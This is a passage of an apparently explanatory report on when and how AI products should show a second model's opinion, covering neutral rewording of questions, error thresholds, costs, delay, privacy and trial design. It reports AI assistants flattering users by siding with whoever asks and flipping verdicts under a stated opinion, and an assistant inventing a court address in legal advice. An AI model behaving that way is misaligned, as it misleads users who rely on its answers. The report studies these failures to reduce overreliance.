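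The sister's version reads: "I lent my sibling £600 last year and have asked for it back. They have the money but want to spend it on a holiday. Is it unreasonable to want it now?" This is no fairer than the original, because it encourages an answer in the sister's favour, but it is useful as a comparison. If the model's answers favour whoever is asking, its verdict is of little use to either sibling, though some of its reasons may still be worth reading.

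Suppose the neutral question produces a suggestion to repay half now, and the sister's version produces support for the sister. The product could then show this:

> **The advice changed when the question left out your opinion.** The first answer supported waiting until autumn. Given the same facts in neutral terms, a second model thought your sister could fairly ask for the money now, and suggested paying half before your holiday. When we asked from your sister's side, it agreed with her. None of these answers takes into account why she needs the money or whether you agreed a date. **See or correct the neutral question.**

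If the neutral answer had matched the first one, the product could have shown the user that the advice stayed the same without their opinion. That match would be better evidence for the advice than agreement between two models that had both read "isn't she?"

None of the user experiments described in this section tested this design. Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann varied how sycophantic a single adviser was, and no participant in either study saw a neutral second answer beside a sycophantic first one. The nearest evidence comes from the group in the number game whose examples did not depend on their guess, but that group had no sycophantic answer to compare them with. Yang and colleagues recommend asking questions without a preferred answer attached, but their evidence is about how models behave. Users might dismiss a neutral answer that contradicts them, or start to doubt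 the assistant when it agrees with them for good reasons.

### What the neutral question can lose

Users often state facts and opinions in the same sentence. In "I think fasting is bad for me because I fainted twice last week", the opinion could slant the answer, but the fainting is a symptom that should change it. If the product shortens this to "Is fasting safe?", the user will get a general answer that could be dangerous for them. The product should remove what the user hopes or concludes and keep what they have seen, done or measured.

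A user's opinion is sometimes evidence. If an experienced electrician believes that a circuit is overloaded, a good adviser should take that seriously. Users also correct models' mistakes, and Huang and Zhang point out that simply counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these corrections from capitulations. When a user objects to an answer, the product can pass on the reason for the objection as a claim to test, without saying who made it or how strongly they feel.

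Rewriting a conflict in neutral terms can also remove its history. "My partner asked where I was last night" sounds harmless, but it means something different if the partner has been threatening the user for months. Without that history, a model may recommend an apology to someone who owes none. The experiments on apologising are therefore hard to read as a simple measure of good advice, because some of the people who refused to apologise may have been right. A product should not automatically rewrite a question from the other person's point of view if the question involves threats or abuse.

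The rewriting usually needs a model too, and that model reads the whole message, including the user's opinion. It may keep the word "demanding" or leave out the sister's reason for asking. Letting the user correct the neutral question helps with missing facts, but it also lets them put their opinion back. The product can accept new facts and still flag loaded words.

### Questions with no right answer

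Measuring overreliance and underreliance requires a right answer, which a question like whether to leave a secure job to retrain as a nurse may not have. Models endorsed 77% of personal choices in the study by Yang and colleagues, but those endorsements can't simply be counted as errors. People are entitled to their preferences, and a friend might well have endorsed many of the same choices.

Part of such a question usually has a factual answer, though. A second opinion can check the cost of the course, the length of the training and a nurse's starting pay as it would any other facts. For the rest, the product can ask for the main reasons on each side and the conditions under which each choice would be better. This follows Yang and colleagues' advice to ask for evidence instead of a verdict on open questions.

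When a moral question is close, an assistant's verdict may reflect little besides the user's own view. On the ten stories in Huang and Zhang's study where Claude Sonnet 5 was most divided, adding a single line with the opposite opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 91.7 percentage points. A product can detect such cases by asking the neutral question several times. If the model sides with the lender in six runs out of ten, it is more accurate to report that the model was divided and give the reasons on each side than to report either verdict. This also leaves the choice with the user, who knows how much the holiday matters and what the sister is like.

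## Deciding when the second opinion should appear

A product can show a second opinion with every answer, or only when the user asks for one, when something suggests that the first answer is wrong, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Each rule may lead users to doubt a different set of correct answers, so the same second opinion can help under one rule and do harm under another.

### A threshold for a single answer

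The break-even error rate from the first section shows whether a second opinion helps on average. The same reasoning works for one answer if the designer can estimate *p*, the chance that this answer is wrong. Let *b* be the fall in overreliance that the second opinion causes, and *h* the rise in underreliance. Showing it changes the expected number of correct decisions by

*p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*h*

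This is positive when

*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, each wrong answer avoided counts *k* times, and the threshold falls to *h* / (*kb* + *h*). The table uses the effects from the first section's worked example, where *b* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.05.

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (*k*) | Show the second opinion if the chance of error exceeds |
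|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 1.1% |

A designer who knows the assistant's error rate but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones can solve for *k* instead. The second opinion is worth showing when *k* exceeds *h*(1 − *p*) / (*bp*). This threshold is about 6 if the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and 33 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

### Comparing the four rules

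Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. A warning signal flags 20 answers, including 7 of the wrong ones. The stakes are high on 20 of the 100 questions, where *k* is 10, and *k* is 1 on the rest. High-stakes answers are as likely as the others to be wrong and to be flagged. If users have a button, they press it for a third of the answers, whether or not the answer is right. People in the film-review experiment behaved roughly this way, except that most of them never pressed the button.

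| Rule | Opinions shown | Wrong answers newly rejected | Right answers newly rejected | Change in correct decisions | Change weighted by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| On request | 33 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| When the signal flags an answer | 20 | 1.1 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| When stakes are high | 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Flagged or high stakes | 36 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | +2.4 |

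Flagged answers are wrong 35% of the time, which is above the 25% threshold. Unflagged answers are wrong about 4% of the time, which is far below 25% but above the 3.2% threshold for high stakes. The last rule therefore shows a second opinion exactly when it is worth showing. However, it does only slightly better than the signal alone and shows 16 more opinions.

*b* and *h* may vary between rules, though the table assumes they don't. People in the film-review experiment seemed to trust the AI less on every review after seeing frequent disagreement, so a check that always appears may raise *h*. A rare warning may get more attention, which could raise *b*, *h* or both.

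### Who checks without being told to

A button works only if people press it when they need it. *The Decision to Verify* gives the best evidence on who does. Its 199 participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and the researchers randomly chose three of the answers to be right and three to be wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or go to any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

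Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI pages for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to question the same chatbot again. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task went.

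People who opened more pages from other AI tools, such as chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate overall, while opening more non-AI pages did not predict accuracy. This is limited evidence for asking a second model, because the association was significant only where the chatbot was already right. Where the chatbot was wrong, and a second model had something to correct, the association was weaker and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

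Participants who generally consulted other AI tools more did better than those who consulted them less, but individual participants did no better on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. This is a correlation, and people who habitually compare AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task. The researchers also chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because web sources conflict, so a second AI tool may often have repeated the first one's mistake.

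Participants' own doubt was also a poor guide. After each question, they rated how difficult it was for the chatbot. Those who rated a question difficult rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. Some may have given a high rating because they had already found a contradiction, so we can't tell from the rating what prompted them to check.

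The chatbot's manner had a smaller effect. Half the participants saw a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who saw a neutral version, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. People familiar with AI terms did not check more than others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

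Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, so the exact split between checkers and non-checkers may not hold elsewhere. But a split of this kind is a problem for second opinions that appear only on request. Of the 63 people who opened no non-AI pages, a few visited other AI tools, but most visited no other site and would probably ignore a button offering a second opinion. Many of the 82 who opened non-AI pages every time would press it even when the answer was fine. A designer could show the second opinion automatically to people who never check and leave it behind a button for the rest, though this would need testing.

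### Signals that steer checking

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a signal of a few words at the start of the answer. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw responses from an AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For one group, a random half of the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

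People in the first-person group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. The impersonal hedges did not significantly raise accuracy. People without any AI scored 74.2%, so the best hedges roughly made up for the harm done by an assistant that was wrong half the time. First-person hedges also influenced which answers people checked, with participants reporting that they did their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

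Because hedges appeared at random, the study provides real values for the threshold formula. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Threshold with equal costs | 26% | 43% |
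| Threshold with *k* at 10 | 3.4% | 7.1% |

The impersonal hedge led people to reject more wrong answers, but it also led them to reject so many right ones that it helps only when an answer is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. These figures come from an exploratory analysis with about 90 people per group, so the difference between the wordings is uncertain. With either wording, an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time should not hedge at random on everyday questions. It needs a way to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong.

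Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested where in an answer to show the model's doubt. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with fixed responses from a small OpenAI model, half of them wrong. A control group saw only the responses. The other groups saw one of three displays:

- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
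- a red background behind each word, darker where the model was less certain

The coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% in the control group. The diagram did not significantly change agreement, but it made people check less. They clicked on links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Some apparently used the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere.

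However, they were better at choosing when to search. People with the diagram searched for about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while the control group's search rates for the two did not differ significantly. So the diagram may mostly have helped people avoid unnecessary searches.

None of the displays made people more accurate. The control group was right 65.7% of the time and the other groups between 61.7% and 64.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were hard and models are often confident even when they are wrong. A display can't direct people to an error that the model gives a low uncertainty score.

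Disagreement between models may be a better signal. In an earlier two-model example, the first answer was wrong half the time when the models disagreed and 6.5% of the time when they agreed. A product could run the second model in the background and show its answer whenever the two conflict, because 50% is well above the 25% threshold. When they agree on an everyday question, it can show nothing. On a question with *k* at 10, even 6.5% is above the threshold, but repeating the shared answer would only reassure the user, so a source or a person would be a better check.

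When only some answers carry warnings, users may take the lack of a warning as approval. Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this. People who never saw hedges judged 33.0% of the AI's wrong answers correctly. In the groups with hedges, people judged 32.8% and 43.6% of the unhedged wrong answers correctly, so a missing hedge did not seem to make a wrong answer more convincing. But half of all responses in those groups carried a hedge, and users might read more into a missing warning where warnings are rare. A product should at least avoid labelling unflagged answers "checked".

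### Nudges for doctors

An experiment with radiologists suggests that experts can't reliably decide for themselves when an AI's answer needs checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

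Researchers have started to run randomised trials of the same problem with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared doctors who received flawed recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. All the doctors had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors in the treatment group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown with a traffic light.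 The rating was the average from three models of different families.

The traffic light shows a panel's opinion as a colour. It is quick to read and singles out particular cases without making the doctor compare several full answers. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the treatment group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is some of the most encouraging evidence so far for second opinions from AI models, because the users were professionals and the models were recent. But half the recommendations were wrong, and at that rate a nudge can raise the average score even if it also makes doctors doubt some good advice. False alarms would matter much more with a model that is right 95% of the time. The doctors also received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the overall result doesn't show how much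 the light contributed.

### When stakes are high

People do not reliably look for a second opinion, even when a mistake could mean losing their home. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems, including evictions, divorces and debts. Only 15 (9.8%) described comparing several models. One described making the models "argue with each other". The share describing any kind of independent check, such as consulting a lawyer or an official source, was 17.3%. In 30 cases (19.6%), people asked other Reddit users for their view while it could still affect what they did.

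Most accounts mentioned neither kind of check. Some people may have checked without saying so, so these figures are minimums. People whose AI-written letter worked may also be more likely to post about it. Still, 13.1% of the accounts described invented or incorrect law, and one person nearly failed to serve a defendant after relying on a court address the AI made up.

People who asked Reddit did not always get a useful second opinion, either. In the legal forums, 66% of comments discussed the substance of the case, but posts received only 2.5 comments on average. Posts in the technology forums averaged 38.4 comments, but only 11% of them discussed the substance. Owens and colleagues note that people turn to AI for legal advice because they lack the expertise to judge it. A product that shows a second opinion only when users ask for one will miss many of these people.

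Showing a check automatically on legal, medical or travel questions would reach them, but the topic alone is a crude guide. The formula depends on how the harms of the two mistakes compare, which can vary with the answer as well as the question. Mery Caldass missed a flight because she accepted an assistant's incomplete answer that she needed no visa. Had the answer been complete, doubting it would have taken her a few minutes on a government website. If the assistant had wrongly told her to apply for an ESTA, she would have lost only a small fee and some time.

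If an assistant advises someone with a sudden, severe headache to stay at home, a second opinion should appear even if the advice is very probably right. If the assistant advises going to the emergency room, a second opinion could be fatal by persuading the person not to go. When rejecting right advice does ten times as much harm as accepting wrong advice, *k* is 0.1 and the threshold rises from 25% to 77%. High-stakes rules should therefore mainly target advice that it is safe to do nothing.

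### Whether users should commit to an answer first

A product can also ask for the user's own answer before it shows the assistant's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a product so that people have to think before they can continue. The review by Kämmer and colleagues found that people discount advice more once they have formed their own estimate, so answering first should reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The threshold for a second opinion therefore applies here too. For doctors, the order can also depend on when the AI gives its suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while doctors were still gathering information, and it reports a sign of overreliance.

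The most recent comparison of cognitive forcing methods tested what people do after they have seen the AI's work, so it does not settle when a second opinion should appear. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

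Overreliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered "what if" questions. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. Yet people rated the "what if" exercise as more helpful, another case in which users' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy.

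Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is doubtful. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The model also reverses the raw results for the tasks, with higher accuracy where the plan contained an error. These reversals may mean that accurate feedback was coded the wrong way round, but until someone resolves the conflict between the model and the raw results, the experiment is weak support for either exercise.

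When users commit to an answer first, that answer can also help determine whether to show a second opinion. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, and users, like those in the panel study, are right 64% of the time on their own. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 39 questions in 100, and the assistant is wrong on about 6 of those, or 16%. That error rate is too low to justify a second opinion when *k* is 1, but high enough when *k* is 3. If the users are experts who are also right 90% of the time, the assistant is wrong in half of the disagreements, and a second opinion is worth showing even on everyday questions.

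Asking for an initial answer therefore makes most sense when users know the subject, as doctors and accountants do in their own fields. Most people don't know whether Puerto Rico requires an ESTA, and making them guess would slow them down, so the product should let them skip this step. It should also withhold the user's answer from both models, since they may otherwise agree with it.

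## What a second opinion costs

The company that adds a second opinion pays for extra computing, and its users spend more time and sometimes give up some privacy. The extra computing is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure, but often not the largest.

### Computing

AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Text a model writes (output) costs more than text it reads (input). In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same rates for Claude Fable 5.2. Google Cloud has charged half as much for Gemini 4 Carbon since 1 December.

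Suppose each of these models reads 1,000 tokens (the user's question and the product's instructions) and writes a 500-token reply, about 375 words. A synthesiser, here a second call to the GPT model, then reads the same 1,000 tokens plus the three replies and writes another 500 tokens. The last column uses GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, at their December prices.

| Design | Top models | Cheaper models |
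|---|---|---|
| One answer (GPT) | 2.8 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Two answers (GPT and Claude) | 5.6 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Three answers and a synthesiser | 11.0 cents | 2.7 cents |
| Second answer on 10% of questions | 3.1 cents | 0.8 cents |

A service that answers 10 million questions a day would pay an extra $280,000 a day to get a second answer from a top model for every question, or $28,000 a day to get one for one in ten questions.

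Running three cheaper models and a synthesiser costs slightly less than getting one answer from a top model. Adding Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, as the second source would raise the cost of a top-model answer by about 1%. But a weak second source can raise many false alarms, which may waste users' time.

Charges for reasoning and web searches can exceed the price of the answer itself. Google Cloud bills a model's reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of the Gemini 4 Carbon answer from 1.4 cents to 5.4. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 1 cent for a web search, plus the tokens the model reads. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens, which cost 2 cents with Fable 5.2. One search and two pages would add at least 5 cents to a 2.8-cent second answer. The search may be worth the cost, since new information corrected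 more persistent errors than repeated questions did in Tran's experiments.

Long conversations make the second answer more expensive than the first. OpenAI stores recently processed text and charges $0.40 per million tokens when GPT-6.2 Astra uses it again. After a chat of 20,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra can reuse the earlier text for about 0.8 cents, while Claude Fable 5.2 would have to read it for the first time, for 16 cents. Sending the second model a short, self-contained question avoids most of this cost.

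### How fast prices are falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a second answer that costs 2.8 cents today would cost about 0.2 cents in a year.

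The rate at which prices fall is uncertain and changes over time. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

A product that always uses the newest models will save much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports token prices only 20% lower than the previous version's. A designer could keep an older model as the second source, but it would raise more false alarms as the first model improved. And if both answers get cheaper at the same rate, adding the second still doubles the bill.

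### Reading time and confusion

At 250 words a minute, a user needs a minute and a half to read a 375-word second answer. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the reading costs 50 cents, about 18 times as much as the computing.

In the previous section's example of 100 answers, showing a second opinion every time led users to reject 1.5 more wrong answers, and showing one only on the 20 flagged answers led them to reject about 1.05 more. In the last row below, the warning signal is disagreement between two models, so the product has to run the second model on all 100 questions to find the 20 answers to flag.

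| Rule | Computing per extra wrong answer rejected | Reading per extra wrong answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Run and show every time | $1.87 | 100 minutes |
| Run and show only on flagged answers | $0.53 | 29 minutes |
| Run every time, show only on disagreement | $2.67 | 29 minutes |

Running the second model in the background costs the company the most but saves users most of the reading. Shortening the second answer to a 25-word sentence would save even more. Users would need six seconds to read it, so if it influenced them as much as the full answer, showing it every time would require about 7 minutes of reading for each extra wrong answer they rejected.

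People who don't want to spend this time will skim, as many participants in the Nobel study seemed to do. More opinions can also make people less sure but no more accurate, as some three-to-two splits did in the panel study.

### Delay

When models work in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest, but when they work in sequence, the waits add up. Suppose three models take 6, 8 and 10 seconds to answer, a reviewer and a synthesiser take 8 seconds each, and the product shows each text once it is complete.

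| Design | User can start reading after | Everything is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| First two answers side by side | 6 seconds | 8 seconds |
| First answer with a visible critique | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Hidden revision | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Three answers merged into one | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |

A side-by-side display doesn't have to delay the first answer. But a user who has read and accepted the first answer may never look at the second, so a product may need to hold back high-stakes answers until the second opinion is ready.

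Making more calls in parallel also raises the chance that one will be slow. If each call has a 5% chance of stalling, at least one of three will stall about 14% of the time. The product can set a time limit and tell the user when a second opinion did not arrive, so that the user doesn't mistake its absence for agreement.

Companies can pay to shorten the wait. Anthropic offers a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. In the example, this could cut the reviewer's time from 8 seconds to about 3, so the hidden revision would arrive after about 9 seconds. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times that rate from March 2027.

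A second opinion costs less when it isn't needed immediately. Anthropic halves its prices for requests it can process in batches, and OpenAI takes 30% or 40% off eligible background requests, depending on whether the customer accepts a two-hour or an eight-hour window. A correction that arrived the same evening would still help someone planning a trip for next month, but it would be too late for someone with a sudden, severe headache.

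### Whether people dislike the checks that help them

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

In newer studies, too, ratings were a poor guide to what reduces overreliance. People gave better ratings to the "what if" exercise that Ghosh and colleagues tested and to the panel study's human-like advisers, but neither significantly reduced it.

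A design can be unpopular without being effective. People may dislike a check because it is slow or often wrong. They can also like a useful check, especially if it saves them effort, as quoted excerpts do.

Dissatisfaction still matters because people can turn the check off or switch to another product. If a check adds 2 correct decisions per 100 for people who keep it on, and 30% turn it off, the average gain across all users falls to 1.4. It falls further if the people who turn it off are those who most often accept wrong answers.

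### Lost trust as a cost or a correction

In *When AI Disagrees* (2026), Chen, Sundar and colleagues show how a second opinion can change trust in the first adviser. They gave 135 US adults an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex used cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, and recommended it as suitable for the participant. The doctor then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

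According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, agreement raised participants' confidence in the recommendation and disagreement lowered it. Disagreement also made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier. These effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like, as more than half did. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

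The experiment measured impressions after one session with a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether patients would refuse a real doctor's treatment. It also can't show whether the lost confidence was justified, because the researchers tested reactions to CareBot's verdict, not whether it was right.

In ordinary use, how much a disagreement should lower users' trust in the first answer depends on how well the second source distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier example, the first answer was right 80% of the time, and a second source agreed with 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, that source disagrees with 8 right ones and 14 wrong ones. After a disagreement, the chance that the first answer is right falls from 80% to 36%, so users should trust it much less. If the source agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, any loss of trust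 would be unjustified.

In the same example, an answer is more likely to be right when the second source agrees and less likely when it disagrees, but 80% of the 100 answers are still right overall. Users who already had the right amount of trust should therefore trust some answers more and others less, with no change on average. If users' average trust falls, either they trusted the adviser too much before, or the second opinion makes them doubt it more than the evidence justifies. Both seem to have been true in the film-review experiment.

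Chen suggests that a doctor could present an AI's disagreement more gently, by telling the patient that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This may protect trust, but it does so whether the objection is right or wrong, and the patient might not realise that the tool disagreed with the recommendation. Sundar suggests explaining why the doctor and the AI might differ, which seems more useful. If the AI's data came mostly from white, Western patients, for example, a patient from elsewhere has a specific reason to give its objection less weight.

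### Privacy with a second provider

A second provider usually receives the user's question and perhaps the whole conversation. In Microsoft's Researcher, those questions may draw on a company's own files. Under terms Microsoft published for the start of 2026, Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, which means it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's contract and data protection terms still apply, and labels show users when Copilot is using Claude.

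Microsoft excludes Anthropic's models from its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data within Europe. It therefore turned the models off by default for customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association, and did not offer them in its government clouds. An administrator in Europe can turn them on for the whole organization, so the person whose conversation goes to Anthropic may have had no say.

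Defaults can also differ between products. Microsoft has a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It is on by default for European accounts created after 25 March 2026, even though the processing takes place outside the EU Data Boundary. Customers can subscribe to updates to Microsoft's list of AI companies that may process their data.

Developers who buy directly from AI companies have to check each provider's data rules. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, though eligible customers can avoid this. Google uses content from the free version of its developer service to improve its products, but not content from the paid version. A developer who uses the free version for second opinions saves money but gives users less privacy.

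A short neutral question reveals less than a full conversation. Removing names helps too, but the facts that matter to the answer may still be sensitive, such as fainting twice in a week or owing money to a relative.

Staying with one provider may reduce accuracy only slightly, because in the earlier estimates, requiring a different provider exposed fewer than one additional error in every ten. That difference may not justify sending a sensitive conversation to another company. A company could also run an openly available model on its own servers, if the model is accurate enough.

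### Why a company might not offer one

The user gets most of the benefit of avoiding a mistake, while the company pays for the check. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions. At the list prices above, one top-model answer per question costs $8.40 in total. A second answer to every question would cost another $8.40 and leave the company with $3.20. If only 10% of questions got a second answer, those answers would cost 84 cents.

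A company that builds its own models has further reasons not to show a rival's answer. It would have to pay the rival, draw attention to its own mistakes and let customers compare the two products every day. Using another of its own models would be cheaper and less embarrassing.

Contradicting a satisfied user is also risky for a company that judges its product by ratings and repeat visits. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. A neutral second answer could therefore improve a user's decision but lower the product's rating. Companies have some reason to prevent errors, since customers may leave after a bad one, as Caldass's reaction suggests, but users who never discover a mistake have no reason to complain.

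Microsoft and Perplexity nevertheless sell products that compare models. Both offer other companies' models, so they can present a disagreement between GPT and Claude as a feature instead of their own failure. Microsoft tells customers they can compare the models' reports and choose between them "with higher confidence". Both companies' customers also use these tools for research, where a longer wait and a higher price are easier to justify than for a quick question.

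Selling second opinions also creates an incentive to make them look valuable, and a seller can have satisfied customers without improving their decisions.

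## Testing whether the design works

To find out whether a second opinion helps, a company has to measure how often users make correct decisions, not how satisfied they are. It can do this in three stages: an offline check of the two sources, a controlled trial with seeded errors, and a randomised test on real users. Each stage costs more than the one before, and the company can reject a bad design at one stage before starting the next.

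Asking people how much they relied on the assistant is not enough. In an experiment that Sun reports, people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately (0.43) with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings explained about 18% of the differences in how often people followed it.

### Checking the pair offline

The designer first measures how often the second source exposes the first model's errors and how often it raises false alarms, using the procedure in the section on choosing a second source. These rates limit how much any display can improve accuracy. In that section's example of two models with shared mistakes, even users who settled every dispute correctly would raise accuracy only from 90% to 94%. If a gain of 4 points wouldn't justify adding the second source, the designer doesn't need to recruit participants.

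The designer should save every answer from this stage, with the model's version and the date, and use the saved answers in the trial. Providers withdraw models at short notice. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 between two experiments because OpenAI had retired the older model.

### The arms of the trial

The controlled trial randomly assigns participants to groups, or arms, that answer the same questions with different help.

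| Arm | What participants see | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The question | How many mistakes people make on their own |
| First answer only | The assistant's answer | The baseline for overreliance and underreliance |
| Second opinion | The first answer and another model's answer | The effect of the design |
| Source links | The first answer and links to pages | Whether a cheaper check does as well |
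| Placebo | The first answer and a restatement of it, as long as the second opinion | The effect of extra reading alone |

The no-AI arm matters because people can make the assistant's mistake without its help. The harm the AI does is the difference in wrong decisions between people who see its suggestions and people who don't. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, included both groups and reports that, on questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more wrong decisions.

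If the placebo reduces overreliance as much as the second opinion does, the benefit comes from slowing people down, and a short pause might work as well for less money. The placebo should have a plain label such as "More detail", because participants would read a restatement labelled "second opinion" as agreement. Even with a plain label, repetition may make the first answer more convincing. Comparing the placebo with the first answer alone will show whether it does.

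Three further arms test sycophancy. Participants in these arms answer each question before seeing any advice. When they are wrong, the product adds their answer to the message ("I think it's Venezuela") and shows a saved reply in which the assistant agreed. One group sees only this reply. Another also sees a second opinion from a model that read the same message. The last group sees a second opinion from a model that received the neutral question without the participant's answer.

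It is better to test participants on their own mistakes than on opinions the researchers assign, because people can easily drop an opinion they never held. These arms should also include some correct opinions, to show whether a neutral second opinion makes people abandon those. The arms only measure what happens after the assistant has given in to the user, so the designer also has to report how often it gave in when the researchers collected the replies.

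### Planting the errors

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a seeded-error task. Its 992 participants chatted with a language model about relationships every day for five days, and for some of them the model remembered earlier chats. At the end, everyone listed unusual uses for a paperclip. An AI window offered 20 suggestions, of which 10 were plausible (resetting a router) and 10 were supposed to be impossible (slicing a loaf of bread). The researchers promised 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. They measured overreliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person submitted.

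People whose model remembered them accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group, but they accepted more plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average. That difference came from an exploratory analysis and may be due to chance, but counting only the impossible suggestions would not have revealed it.

The task also shows how planted errors can mismeasure overreliance. One supposedly impossible use for a paperclip was as a replacement compass needle, but a magnetised steel paperclip can do that job, so a participant who knew this and accepted the suggestion would have been counted as overreliant. Participants also knew that copying a bad suggestion carried no penalty beyond the lost bonus, so some may have submitted suggestions they didn't believe. An independent expert needs to confirm that planted errors are wrong, and accepting them needs to carry a penalty.

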